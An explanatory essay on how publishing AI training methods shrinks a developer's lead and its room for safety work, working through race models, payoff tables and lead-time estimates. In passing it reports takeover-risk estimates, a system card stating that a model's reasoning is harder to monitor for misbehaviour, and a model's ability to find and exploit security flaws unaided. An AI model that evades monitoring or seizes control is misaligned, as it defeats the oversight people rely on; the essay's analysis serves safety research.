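# Openness about AI methods: effects on races between developers and on their margin for safety

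## What developers can disclose, and what a lead is

Companies and institutes that build AI systems decide how much to disclose about how they made each one. Some publish their code, their training data and an account of every step, while others publish almost none of this. For about a decade, researchers have disagreed about how this choice affects competition between developers and how much room for caution it leaves the leading developer.

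One side argues that publishing methods narrows the gaps between developers. Rivals who can read a leader's methods catch up sooner, and developers who would never have found those methods alone get close to the leader. A developer with several close rivals cannot stop to test a system, or settle for a safer and slower one, without being overtaken.

Others argue that openness gives developers less reason to hurry. Developers hurry because a rival whose progress they cannot see may be ahead of them, and because they expect the winner to keep the gains. If everybody publishes, each developer knows roughly where the others stand, and the losers still get a share of what the winner learned.

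The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) is an early statement of the worry that openness would close the gaps between developers, and of the hope that shared gains would make rivals easier to work with.

### Kinds of openness

Bostrom treated openness as several separate choices, each a matter of degree, whereas both arguments sound as though a developer is either open or closed. He listed openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities, and goals and governance. He pointed out that even the most open laboratories of his day could have gone much further, for example by putting live cameras and microphones in their offices so that outsiders could follow research meetings, or by hiring out their staff to groups working on the same problems.

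Published source code can save other people work, as it has with Olmo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) studied one question about training. Its team built a one-billion-parameter model from scratch using the architecture and training infrastructure of OLMo 2, so it did not have to design its own. The team also took its data from OLMo 2, using 50 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) from a published mixture of 60 per cent high-quality web text, 20 per cent mathematics, 7 per cent general material such as Wikipedia, and other material.

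Scientific findings can spread without any code. An example is the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a fraction of a model's parameters to process each token, so a large model takes about as much compute to run as a small one. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai among the developers whose leading systems now use it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its current flagship model, discloses both a safety technique and the model's capabilities. It outlines GPT-Red, an automated attacker that keeps trying to trick the model during training so that the model learns to resist. OpenAI reports that resistance to malicious instructions hidden in outside content rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent. It also states that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems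 and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Developers can also be open about their goals and governance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 refers readers to a public constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, and a public Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to test them for catastrophic risks.

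A post from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, divides what developers can disclose into technical information (papers, data, source code) and strategic information (goals, forecasts, who sits on the ethics board). Technical information saves a competitor work in building a system, and from here on "openness about methods" means publishing it. Information about goals and governance doesn't save that work. A competitor who reads Anthropic's constitution, for example, learns what Anthropic is aiming for but gets no closer to a working system.

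Safety techniques and capabilities are harder to classify. A method that makes a model more reliable also makes it a better product, and Bostrom thought sharing safety techniques was plainly good provided it did not spill over too much into other kinds of openness. News about a capability doesn't explain how to build it, but competitors learn that it is possible, which may be enough to shift money and people. In slides for a talk, Bostrom (2017) put the word "capability" in brackets between safety measures and values on one side and code, science and data on the other, which seems about right. Here, "openness about capabilities" means telling outsiders what a system can do, or how fast work is going, without telling them how to build it.

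The 2017 list leaves out a model's weights, which are what most people now have in mind when they speak of open AI. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. *Puro-2B* (2026) separates "open-weight" releases from "open-recipe" releases, which also include the data or a way to reconstruct it, the code, and settings detailed enough for others to repeat the work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. People who download such a model can use and adapt it, but they cannot recreate it, and they learn much less about how to make a better one than they would from the recipe.

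### Leads, races and prizes

The frontier is the highest capability any developer has reached at a given time. A lead is the time the nearest rival would need to reach the leader's present capability.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose a speed of development at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of all its past speeds, and the frontier is the higher of the two capabilities. The lead is the time the rival would need, at its current speed, to reach the leader's current capability: (leader's capability − rival's capability) ÷ rival's speed. Suppose the leader is at 10 and the rival is at 7. If the rival is going at full speed, the lead is 3 units of time. If the rival drops to half speed, the lead becomes 6, even though the leader's capability has not changed.

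This matters when reading published estimates, which often measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Mozilla puts the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at about 4.4 months, using data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task (in human working time) an AI system can complete. Closed models handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models do, which is 0.8 of a doubling. Task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they were at the open models' current level about 4.4 months ago. It doubles every 3.9 months for open models, so they would need about 3.1 months to reach the closed models' current level, and this is the lead in the sense used here. All of these figures come from fitted trends, so the decimals are unreliable. The gap between open and closed models also differs from the gap between first and second place. The top four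 models in Mozilla's ranking of 1 September 2026 were all closed, and a closed leader's nearest rival may well be another closed developer, only weeks behind.

The safety margin is the part of a lead that a developer can give up, by delaying or by building a safer but weaker system, and still stay ahead. A developer three months ahead can hold its system back for two months of extra testing and still be a month ahead, provided that the rival does not speed up. A safeguard that makes the system slower or less capable also shortens the lead, because the rival can match a weaker system sooner.

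Here, a race is a competition in which each developer can improve its chance of finishing first by accepting more risk. If caution does not slow developers down, they may compete fiercely, but they are not in a race in this sense.

The prize is what the winner of a race gets that the losers do not, such as revenue, prestige and perhaps influence over everything that comes afterwards. Enmity, written e, is how much less a team values a rival's safe success than its own. The term comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which presents an early mathematical model of AI competition. The model gives a team's own safe success a value of 1, a rival's safe success 1 − e, and a disaster 0. A team with e = 0 does not care who builds the system as long as it is safe, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. A team could conceivably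 prefer disaster to a rival's success, which would put e above 1, but the paper leaves out this case.

### How two developers end up cutting safety

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no participant can gain by changing only its own choice. It can still be a bad outcome, because every participant might do better under a different set of choices.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes one version of a race between two developers. In every round, each developer chooses, without seeing the other's choice, whether to work safely and advance 1 step or unsafely and advance 1.5. Working unsafely is the better choice in any single round, whatever the other developer does, but it adds to the risk of losing out later.

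*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives the expected totals over a whole race for developers who never change policy. Two safe developers get 59 each. If only one cuts safety, the safe developer gets 5.4 and the unsafe one gets 121.6, including the prize, multiplied by its chance of escaping the risk. Two unsafe developers get 68 each, multiplied by the same chance. The table assumes a risk of 30 per cent, and each cell gives A's total and then B's.

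| | B develops safely | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| **A develops safely** | 59, 59 | 5.4, 85.1 |
| **A cuts safety** | 85.1, 5.4 | 47.6, 47.6 |

If B is careful, A gets 59 by being careful and 85.1 by cutting safety. If B cuts safety, A gets 5.4 by being careful and 47.6 by cutting it too. A does better by cutting safety in both cases. B faces the same payoffs, so both cut safety and each gets 47.6, when each would have got 59 if both had been careful. Neither can fix this alone, because a developer that switches to being careful while the other cuts safety gets only 5.4.

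The result depends on the size of the risk. Below about 51.5 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both developers to cut safety. If the risk is under about 13 per cent, this is not a dilemma, because the developers earn more when both cut safety than when neither does. Between about 51.5 and 92 per cent, there are two equilibria, one in which both cut safety and one in which neither does, and each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Above about 92 per cent, the only equilibrium is for neither to cut safety.

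They earn more in a calculation that assumes a failure hurts only the developer who took the risk. A serious AI accident might hurt others too. The table also leaves out that real developers watch each other and respond.

### What developers publish about training in late 2026

Openness was part of OpenAI's brand when it started, but the company is now a clear example of a developer that keeps its methods to itself. The data and training section of the GPT-6 Astra system card has only two short, general paragraphs on how OpenAI made the model. OpenAI filtered "diverse datasets", trained the model on them, and used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make it reason before it answers. The section omits the model's architecture, its size and the amount of computing power used. Yet the card as a whole is long, and parts of it reflect badly on OpenAI. For instance, OpenAI reports that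 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor for misbehaviour than its predecessor's.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows a European Union form, discloses a little more. The form provides size bands, and OpenAI ticked the highest one for each kind of material: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The summary lists one large public dataset, the web archive Common Crawl, and three earlier OpenAI models that generated synthetic training data. A competitor cannot learn from it how OpenAI mixed this material, in what order, or at what cost.

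Anthropic does much the same. Its card of 1 September has more than 200 pages, nearly all on evaluations, and less than one page on training data and process. Anthropic calls the data a "proprietary mix" of public information, public and private datasets and synthetic data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also uses the European form.

Ai2 does nearly the opposite. According to *Puro-2B*, its Olmo releases include the data, the training and evaluation code, the logs, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 announced a week of "fully open releases", which aimed to make the entire stack behind AI available to researchers. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* shows how specific such documents can be. It describes a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are active for any one token,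 and names the chips. It also says the first stage of training used 7.1 trillion tokens from open collections, and lists the five stages that followed.

*Puro-2B* finds that some open-recipe models match or beat several open-weight models of similar size, but these models have only around two or three billion parameters. The detailed recipes are for models well behind the frontier.

Developers that release weights but hold back most of the rest fall between Ai2 and OpenAI. Meta does this with some of its models. It published the weights of Muse Spark Open but kept the more advanced Muse Wonder closed. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, cited security and performance as the reasons Meta generally does not release its best technology, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Reflection AI has disclosed more than most of this group. *Reflection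 AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that in October the company released a model's weights together with recipes for post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on a hundred-point scale. Two developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81. Three far more influential ones, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, slightly below the average of 36 for the middle group, which includes OpenAI and Anthropic. Training data and computing power were among the subjects that companies disclosed least about. The overall average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index's questions and list of companies, but some of it reflects less disclosure. In 2024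 AI21 Labs, one of the best scorers, disclosed how much computation it had used for training, and in 2025 it no longer did.

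## How published methods shrink a lead, and what the lead buys

The leading developers keep most of their training methods to themselves. Bostrom's central argument is that openness would narrow the gaps between developers. They can build different things because their algorithms, computing power and data differ, and publishing the algorithms or the code removes the first difference. Computing power and data would still separate them, but more developers should be able to build something close to the best. Bostrom expected this to make the last stage of a race to advanced AI closer, which would leave the leader less room for safety.

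A footnote in his paper uses a small model, which he calls "too simple to be realistic", to show how strong the effect could be. Suppose a system takes k key ideas to build, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. Someone working alone for y years has a probability p = 1 − e^(−ry) of finding a particular idea, and p^k of finding them all. A group of n people who share what they find has a probability q = 1 − e^(−nry) of finding a particular idea in the same time, and q^k of finding them all.

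If a system needs five ideas and ry = 0.1, a group of ten has about a 10 per cent chance of building it, and a lone researcher has less than one chance in 100,000. If somebody publishes four of the five ideas, the group's chance rises to 63 per cent and the lone researcher's to 9.5 per cent. The group goes from being about 13,000 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher to less than seven times as likely. So publication narrows a gap most when the gap rests on several unpublished findings that a rival would have to make one after another.

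Publishing methods does much less to shrink a lead that rests on chips. Bostrom thought that a company or small group was more likely to pull far ahead through an algorithmic breakthrough than by controlling most of the world's computing power. If so, publishing methods removes the likelier source of a very large lead. The originator still keeps some lead, because rivals need time and effort to copy a published idea.

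### What a close race rules out

A developer with close rivals may be unable to pause. Bostrom's example is a safety measure that takes six months to design, build in and test after the rest of the system is working. The developer can't do this work early, because the measure depends on details of the finished system. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a developer that stops for six months may lose the lead to somebody less careful.

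A close race also makes it hard to run a safer system that performs worse. Bostrom imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, or a safe AI whose developer has deliberately limited its abilities. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), a set of proposals from a non-profit that forecasts AI development, gives more current examples. A developer could decline to train a model against its own written reasoning, forbid long chains of reasoning that people can't interpret, or pay for other AI systems to watch for misbehaviour. The proposals also mention safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient, which companies might jointly agree to use if the government capped the risk each could take.

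One can roughly convert such a handicap into time. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that developers' computing power doubles every six months. If two developers differed only in computing power, a nine-month lead would give the leader 2^(9/6), or about 2.8, times as much as its rival, so it could use a method 2.8 times less efficient and still be level. A four-month lead would offset a factor of only 1.6. The leader would need to be about 20 months ahead to absorb a tenfold handicap, and about 40 months ahead to absorb Bostrom's hundredfold handicap.

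That looks out of reach for a developer with a lead of only months. The hundredfold case makes more sense if the leader has a fundamentally different kind of system, one that outperforms its rivals' even when running very slowly. Bostrom also thought the slowdown might be temporary. A leader could use the slow system until researchers found a safe one without the slowdown, or until it had persuaded other developers and governments to accept limits.

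### A nine-month lead

Suppose a developer is nine months ahead of its nearest rival and needs six months for a safety measure of the kind Bostrom described. It can pause development, finish the safety work and still be three months ahead. If it has published its methods and the rival now needs only four months to catch up, the developer is two months short. It can go ahead without finishing the safety work, or finish it and let the rival pass.

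In this example, publication cut the lead by five months, which did harm because it left the developer with less than the six months its safety work needed. The developer could still have finished that work if the lead had fallen from fifteen months to ten, and could not have finished it in either case if the lead had fallen from four to two. Losing lead time changes the outcome only for safety work that fits into the longer lead but not the shorter one.

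The example also assumes that the rival has enough chips to use what it reads. If the rival instead needs both the methods and more computing power, and can work on getting both at the same time, the lead is the longer of the two times. In the table, the rival takes nine months to get the methods working if they are secret and four if they are public.

| Time the rival needs to get the computing power | Lead if methods are secret | Lead if methods are public | Result of a six-month pause if methods are public |
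|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 9 months | 4 months | 2 months short |
| 8 months | 9 months | 8 months | 2 months to spare |
| 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 6 months to spare |

If a rival needs a year to get enough chips, publishing the methods does not shorten the leader's lead. A rival with a quarter of the leader's computing power would need that year if it had to match what the leader has now and doubled its supply every six months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, points to a similar barrier in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarised in July 2026. He argues that a secret project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the official ones.

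This barrier is weaker than the table suggests, because some published methods, such as the mixture-of-experts design, reduce the computing power a rival needs. If a leader publishes a way to train the same model with half the computation, its rivals need half as many chips. A chip shortage also doesn't protect a leader from a competitor that already has plenty of chips, as a frontier developer's closest competitor probably does.

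### What a month of delay is worth

The AI Futures Project has estimated what a cautious leader might gain. Its example covers the period between an AI that fully automates coding and one that outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance that AI systems irreversibly take control from people. Under a safety-case regime, outside assessors estimate the risk from each company's work, and the government makes the company keep it below a limit. This lowers the chance of AI systems taking control to about 40 per cent while the United States stays ahead of China.

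These numbers are judgments that the AI Futures Project gives "for the sake of example", and it says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. They also don't isolate the effect of delay. The example has three companies and an average risk of roughly 1 per cent a month. If each company ran a 1 per cent risk every month for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42 per cent, close to the stated 40. If the regime stretched takeoff by a year at the same monthly risk, the total would be about 60 per cent. So the monthly figure seems to be based on a takeoff of about the original length, with much of the improvement coming from safer designs, better monitoring and the other precautions that the regime would encourage.

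Gan turns the example into a model of delay by assuming that the drop from 75 to 40 per cent would come from a developer pausing for 12 months at the start of takeoff while safety research continues. The model uses hazard, the rate at which a disaster occurs given that it has not yet occurred. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives a total, H, and the probability of disaster is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75 per cent corresponds to H = 1.39.

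In Gan's model, safety research during the pause produces knowledge that makes every later stage less dangerous. Each month of it cuts the hazard still to come by about 8 per cent. The pause also adds a little hazard, because the developer still has its existing systems. For a pause of L months, the total is

H = 0.027 × (1 − e^(−0.086L)) + 1.39 × e^(−0.086L).

The first part is the danger during the pause and the second is the danger afterwards. Setting L to 12 gives the 40 per cent that Gan assumed. A nine-month pause gives 48 per cent, a six-month pause 57 per cent and a four-month pause 63 per cent. On these assumptions, shortening the pause a developer can take from nine months to four raises the risk by about 15 percentage points.

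Gan also estimates the value of an extra month gained by doing research slightly more slowly throughout takeoff. If the full-speed risk is 75 per cent, the extra month lowers H by 0.083 and the risk to about 73 per cent. If the full-speed risk is 25 per cent, it lowers H by only 0.017 and the risk to just under 24 per cent. Losing a month of lead should therefore matter much less to someone who thinks takeoff is fairly safe to begin with.

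In Bostrom's example, the safety work takes six months, and four months of it may not help at all if an unfinished safeguard doesn't work. Gan's model assumes that every month of research helps. Real safety work probably includes both kinds, so a short lead would still be useful, but it might not be long enough to finish the most important safeguard.

They also differ on when to stop. Gan's pause comes at the start, and in the model a month of safety research is equally productive at every stage. Bostrom's safety measure can't be carried out until the system is nearly complete. The AI Futures Project also wants most of the slowing to happen late in takeoff, because haste is more dangerous then and the AI systems available to help with the research are more capable. Gan's calibration puts three quarters of the danger in the second half of the rise in capability, which takes only about three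 months at full speed. A developer that has used up its lead by then has no time left to slow down for the most dangerous part.

### How much lead cautious plans assume

Other recent plans differ widely in how much time they set aside for safety work. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks strategies by the political will behind them. Plan A has strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months. Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A, rising to 75 per cent under Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes an effort on safety.

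A more detailed version of Plan C appears in *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* (2026), a summary of draft research notes. The plan is for a responsible company that is one to twelve months ahead and willing to slow down for several months. The company keeps improving its models until they are capable enough to take over AI research and safety research. It then pauses and works to make them trustworthy enough for that job. The company uses most of its lead in this pause but keeps some back, because the AI systems will need time to work safely after they take over the research.

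In the nine-month example, a developer that spends six months of its lead on safety has three months left. It may need them to deal with rivals who will soon have equally powerful and less safe systems. It might persuade them to adopt its safety methods, press for regulation, or try to stay ahead of them. If this takes four months, the nine-month lead was too short. The roadmap says that a takeover by AI systems is arguably the most likely outcome even with a responsible leader.

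In *planning for extreme ai risks*, the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research plans for an imaginary responsible developer called Magma. One outcome it considers is that frontier developers pause together for more than four months. The AI Futures Project's far more ambitious *AI 2040* (2026) describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo still puts the risk of catastrophe under this plan at about 15 per cent, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

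None of these plans shows that a particular number of months would be enough. The plans for a single company mostly start from the lead it might have and describe how best to use it. The AI Futures Project's figures suggest that the first months reduce risk the most. It estimates that what a country can do alone while staying ahead would lower the risk by 35 points, and that a decade of international cooperation would lower it by about another 25. But the plans differ in much more than their length, and the estimates are guesses about systems that don't exist yet.

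A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog argues that a deep understanding of how to make AI safe could easily take many years, and that developers in a competitive industry can't count on having that long. The author expects that they can manage without it, partly because serious misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) seems possible to detect. On this view, the difference between a four-month and a nine-month lead may matter less than it does in Bostrom's example, because neither is long enough to reach a deep understanding and quicker methods might fit into either.

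### How much of a lead secrecy can keep

A developer that publishes nothing still loses some of its lead. Researchers change jobs, and Bostrom listed the movement of staff and interns as an important way for ideas to spread. Rivals also make the same discoveries themselves. Weak security can shrink the lead too. The AI Futures Project thinks American AI companies are far from able to keep out a determined state, and that China might therefore have their most capable systems soon after they do.

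The loss from publishing is therefore the difference between the lead with publication and the lead that would survive without it. Suppose that theft, departing staff and independent discovery would reduce the nine-month lead to five months anyway. Publishing then shortens the lead by one month, to four, instead of by five. The six-month pause is impossible either way, because a five-month lead is already too short for it.

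This is a good reply to anyone who compares openness with perfect secrecy, but the two policies still differ. A thief or a new employer gets part of what the leader knows, while publishing a method gives it to every competitor at once. A company can also improve its security. The AI Futures Project thinks slowing down while working hard on security might leave the United States with a larger lead once AI surpasses human abilities.

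Leaks have another effect that favours a leader who stops. The project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. Chinese companies use algorithms discovered in the United States and distil American models, training their own models on the answers of stronger ones. If American companies stopped, there would be nothing new to copy. If China would need four to eight months at its present speed, taking a year would mean going at between a third and two thirds of that speed.

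So a leader that pauses may lose less of its lead than the present gap suggests. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* goes further and calls an early slowdown "basically free" if China's progress comes mostly from leaked American models and algorithms. But this holds only if followers stop getting new material. A leader can't take back methods it has already published, and a second American company that doesn't pause will keep supplying followers with new models to learn from.

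The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* would have frontier developers publish their architectures and training methods under a verified agreement between the United States and China, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). The project considers it less desirable for the United States to publish everything alone, though it says this depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the methods anyway.

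### Whether the leader can use the time

Delay helps only if somebody does useful safety work in the meantime. In Gan's model, having a capable system and training a stronger one are separate dangers, and a pause stops only the second. If safety researchers learn nothing during the pause, making it longer makes things worse, because the developer spends more months exposed to the system it already has and then takes the same risks with the next one.

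It is uncertain whether researchers would learn enough, even with more capable AI systems. The roadmap predicts that AI will greatly speed up safety research, but that people will become the bottleneck because they will have to hold the systems back until they understand the research well enough to check it. A month with better AI assistants could be worth several ordinary months of research, or it could produce results that nobody trusts in time to use them.

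A developer could also do safety work without a lead if it stopped improving its models, put all its resources into safety, let others overtake it and gave them the results. The roadmap takes this option seriously, and Redwood Research includes being willingly overtaken among the possible outcomes for Magma. If it worked, a shorter lead would matter much less. It fails if the new leader ignores the results because they make its system slower or weaker. The roadmap considers this plausible, but warns that a company might believe it for self-serving reasons. It also considers the option very unlikely because of company politics, since chief executives will push to stay ahead.

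The same pressure limits what a margin can achieve. A developer with a nine-month lead that plans to spend none of it on safety is no safer than one with a four-month lead, and publishing its methods takes no time away from safety work. Publishing may even help a more careful competitor catch up. Bostrom's argument needs a leader who would slow down if its lead were long enough, and how often real leaders have done so is a separate question. The roadmap assumes a responsible company but predicts much less reasonable behavior in practice.

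## Why evenly matched racers take more risk

Armstrong and colleagues described a simple model of a race in 2013 and published it in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. In the model, leaders are more careful when their lead is longer, purely out of self-interest. A leader that is well ahead can take precautions because no rival gains by overtaking it.

### The model

In the race, n teams compete to build the first AI, which Armstrong and colleagues assume will transform the world. Each team has a capability c, which is how well it would do if it took no precautions. Each team's capability is random and independent of the others', with all values between 0 and µ equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a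 disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers do no harm, because they never finish an AI.

A team values a disaster at 0, its own safe win at 1, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. Enmity therefore depends on how much the team fears disaster as well as on how much it dislikes losing. Suppose that, compared with winning safely, a team would be 1 unit worse off if a rival won safely and 5 units worse off in a disaster. Its enmity is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2, even if it very much wants to win.

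A team that takes every safety precaution loses one point of score, so µ shows how large the differences in capability can be compared with that loss. If µ is 0.1, the weakest possible team can beat the strongest by skipping a little over a tenth of the precautions. If µ is 10, skipping all of them usually doesn't change who wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes µ as the average difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

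### How the gap sets the leader's safety

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the second team a reason to overtake it.

To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to make up the gap in capability by cutting its own safety to just under s − gap. It would then win, and its AI would work with a probability of about s − gap, so winning this way is worth s − gap. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets s(1 − e). The second team is indifferent when

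s − gap = s(1 − e), which gives s = gap ÷ e.

If the leader's safety level is higher than gap ÷ e, the second team does better by overtaking. The leader therefore chooses gap ÷ e, or total safety if gap ÷ e is more than 1.

For example, if e is 0.5 and the gap is 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4. The second team would have to cut its safety to 0.2 to win, an outcome worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.2, half of 0.4. If the leader had chosen 0.6, the second team could have won with a safety of just under 0.4, and letting the leader win would have been worth only 0.3.

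Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, also work out the second team's level of safety. When the slightest edge decides the race, that level is (1 − e) times the leader's, or 0.2 in this example, which puts the second team's score just behind the leader's. The second team never builds anything, so its own recklessness does no harm, but the leader would lose by being any more careful.

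Halving the gap in capability halves the leader's safety. With e still at 0.5, narrowing the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers safety from 0.4 to 0.2 and raises the probability of disaster from 60 to 80 per cent. Two teams with exactly the same capability take no precautions, however capable they are, so disaster is certain and both get 0. If both chose total safety and left the winner to chance, each could expect a payoff of 0.75. But neither can stick to total safety alone, because the other would win outright by being very slightly less careful.

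A leader is totally safe when its gap is at least e. If e is 0.5, a fall in the gap from 1.2 to 0.6 leaves safety at 1, while a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 lowers it from 1 to 0.8.

### When teams know less

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. It fits 2026 less well, because developers now publish long evaluations of their models.

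Since all n teams are equally ignorant, they all choose the same safety level, s. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the one in n races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ ÷ (en).

In a third case, each team knows its own capability but not the others'. The same trade-off between gain and loss then leads a team with capability x to choose a safety level of x ÷ (en − e + 1). Weak teams take more risk than strong teams, which are careful because they will probably win anyway.

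Averaging over all the capabilities that chance might produce gives the overall probability of disaster. In the table, safety never goes above 1.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ ÷ (en) | 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Only its own capability, x | x ÷ (en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)^n/[(n + 1)µ^n] |
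| Everyone's capability | gap ÷ e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ < e; otherwise 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)^(n+1)/[e(n + 1)µ^n] |

Two examples show how much the answer depends on µ and e. Both have two teams.

| | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 77.8% | 66.7% |

In the top row, teams that know nothing choose total safety. Cutting safety by 0.01 would raise both their chance of winning and the risk of disaster by half a percentage point, so they would gain nothing. Teams that know only their own capability choose a safety of half that capability. The winner's capability averages 1.33, so its safety averages 0.67. When everyone knows everything, the leader is totally safe in the quarter of races where the capability gap is at least 1. In the other three quarters,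 the second team is close enough to make the leader cut safety, and the risk of disaster averages about 56 per cent, which brings the average over all races to 41.7 per cent.

Here every extra piece of knowledge makes things worse, which Armstrong and colleagues call "the curse of too much information". In the bottom row, though, public information is safer than private information. A team with the highest possible capability, 0.5, always chooses a safety of 0.33 if it doesn't know its rival's capability. With public information, it chooses 0.8 if the rival is at 0.1 and only 0.1 if the rival is at 0.45. Public information therefore makes uneven races safer and close ones more dangerous, and in this example the gain in safety is larger on average.

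The difference is much bigger when teams are friendlier. If e falls to 0.1 and µ stays at 0.5, the formulas give a risk of 18.7 per cent when capabilities are public and 69.7 per cent when each team knows only its own. Although these teams barely mind losing, the weakest have so little chance of winning that they lose almost nothing by cutting safety. Teams slightly above them then cut safety too, so as not to let somebody less careful win, and this continues up to the strongest teams. Real developers who were this friendly could probably avoid this, for instance by agreeing on a minimum standard, so the 69.7 per cent figure is a poor guide to how they would behave.

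As µ gets larger, public information again becomes more dangerous than private information. With private information, a race goes badly only if the winner, and therefore every team, is weak, and the probability of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µ^n. With public information, a race goes badly whenever the top two teams are close, and the probability of that shrinks only in proportion to 1/µ.

### Adding teams

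With more teams, the best two are likely to be closer together in capability. The average gap between them is µ ÷ (n + 1), which is a third of µ with two teams and a sixth with five. Adding teams therefore always raises the risk when capabilities are public. It also raises the risk when nobody knows any team's capability, unless µ is large enough that every team chooses total safety anyway.

Private information is different, as the table shows. Enmity is 0.5 throughout.

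| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, nobody's capability known | 0% | 60% |
| µ = 1, only own capability known | 55.6% | 72.2% |
| µ = 1, everyone's capability known | 41.7% | 67.2% |
| µ = 5, nobody's capability known | 0% | 0% |
| µ = 5, only own capability known | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| µ = 5, everyone's capability known | 9.7% | 21.9% |

When µ is 5 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five cuts the risk by more than half. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. But the benefit is small in absolute terms, because at this level of enmity five teams are safer than two only when µ is above about 3.8, and the risk is already down to about 5 per cent by then.

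Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge would usually help. Splitting a team would be useful only in very specific situations, and the new teams would somehow have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities.

Gan uses a quite different model and also finds that having more competitors makes matters worse. If the industry's total danger at a given level of effort doesn't depend on the number of companies, each company races harder when there are more of them. If each company instead adds its own danger, each may put less of its computing power into research as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

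### From published methods to a smaller gap

"Public information" in the model is a form of openness about capabilities, not the publication of methods. In all three information cases, the model draws the teams' capabilities at random from the same range. The cases differ only in what the teams know about those capabilities.

If openness about methods helps the second team more than the leader, the gap between them shrinks, and in the model a smaller gap makes the leader less safe. The model supports only the second of these steps. Bostrom gave a verbal argument for the first, and at that point in his paper he cites the model only for the expectation that more developers would be near the frontier.

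Whether the inference holds depends on who benefits from publication. If a published method raises every team's capability by the same amount, the gap between teams and the leader's safety stay the same. If it brings the teams closer together, the risk can rise a lot. For two teams with e at 1 and public capabilities, the risk rises from 41.7 to 66.7 per cent if publication halves the width of the range their capabilities can fall in, from 2 to 1.

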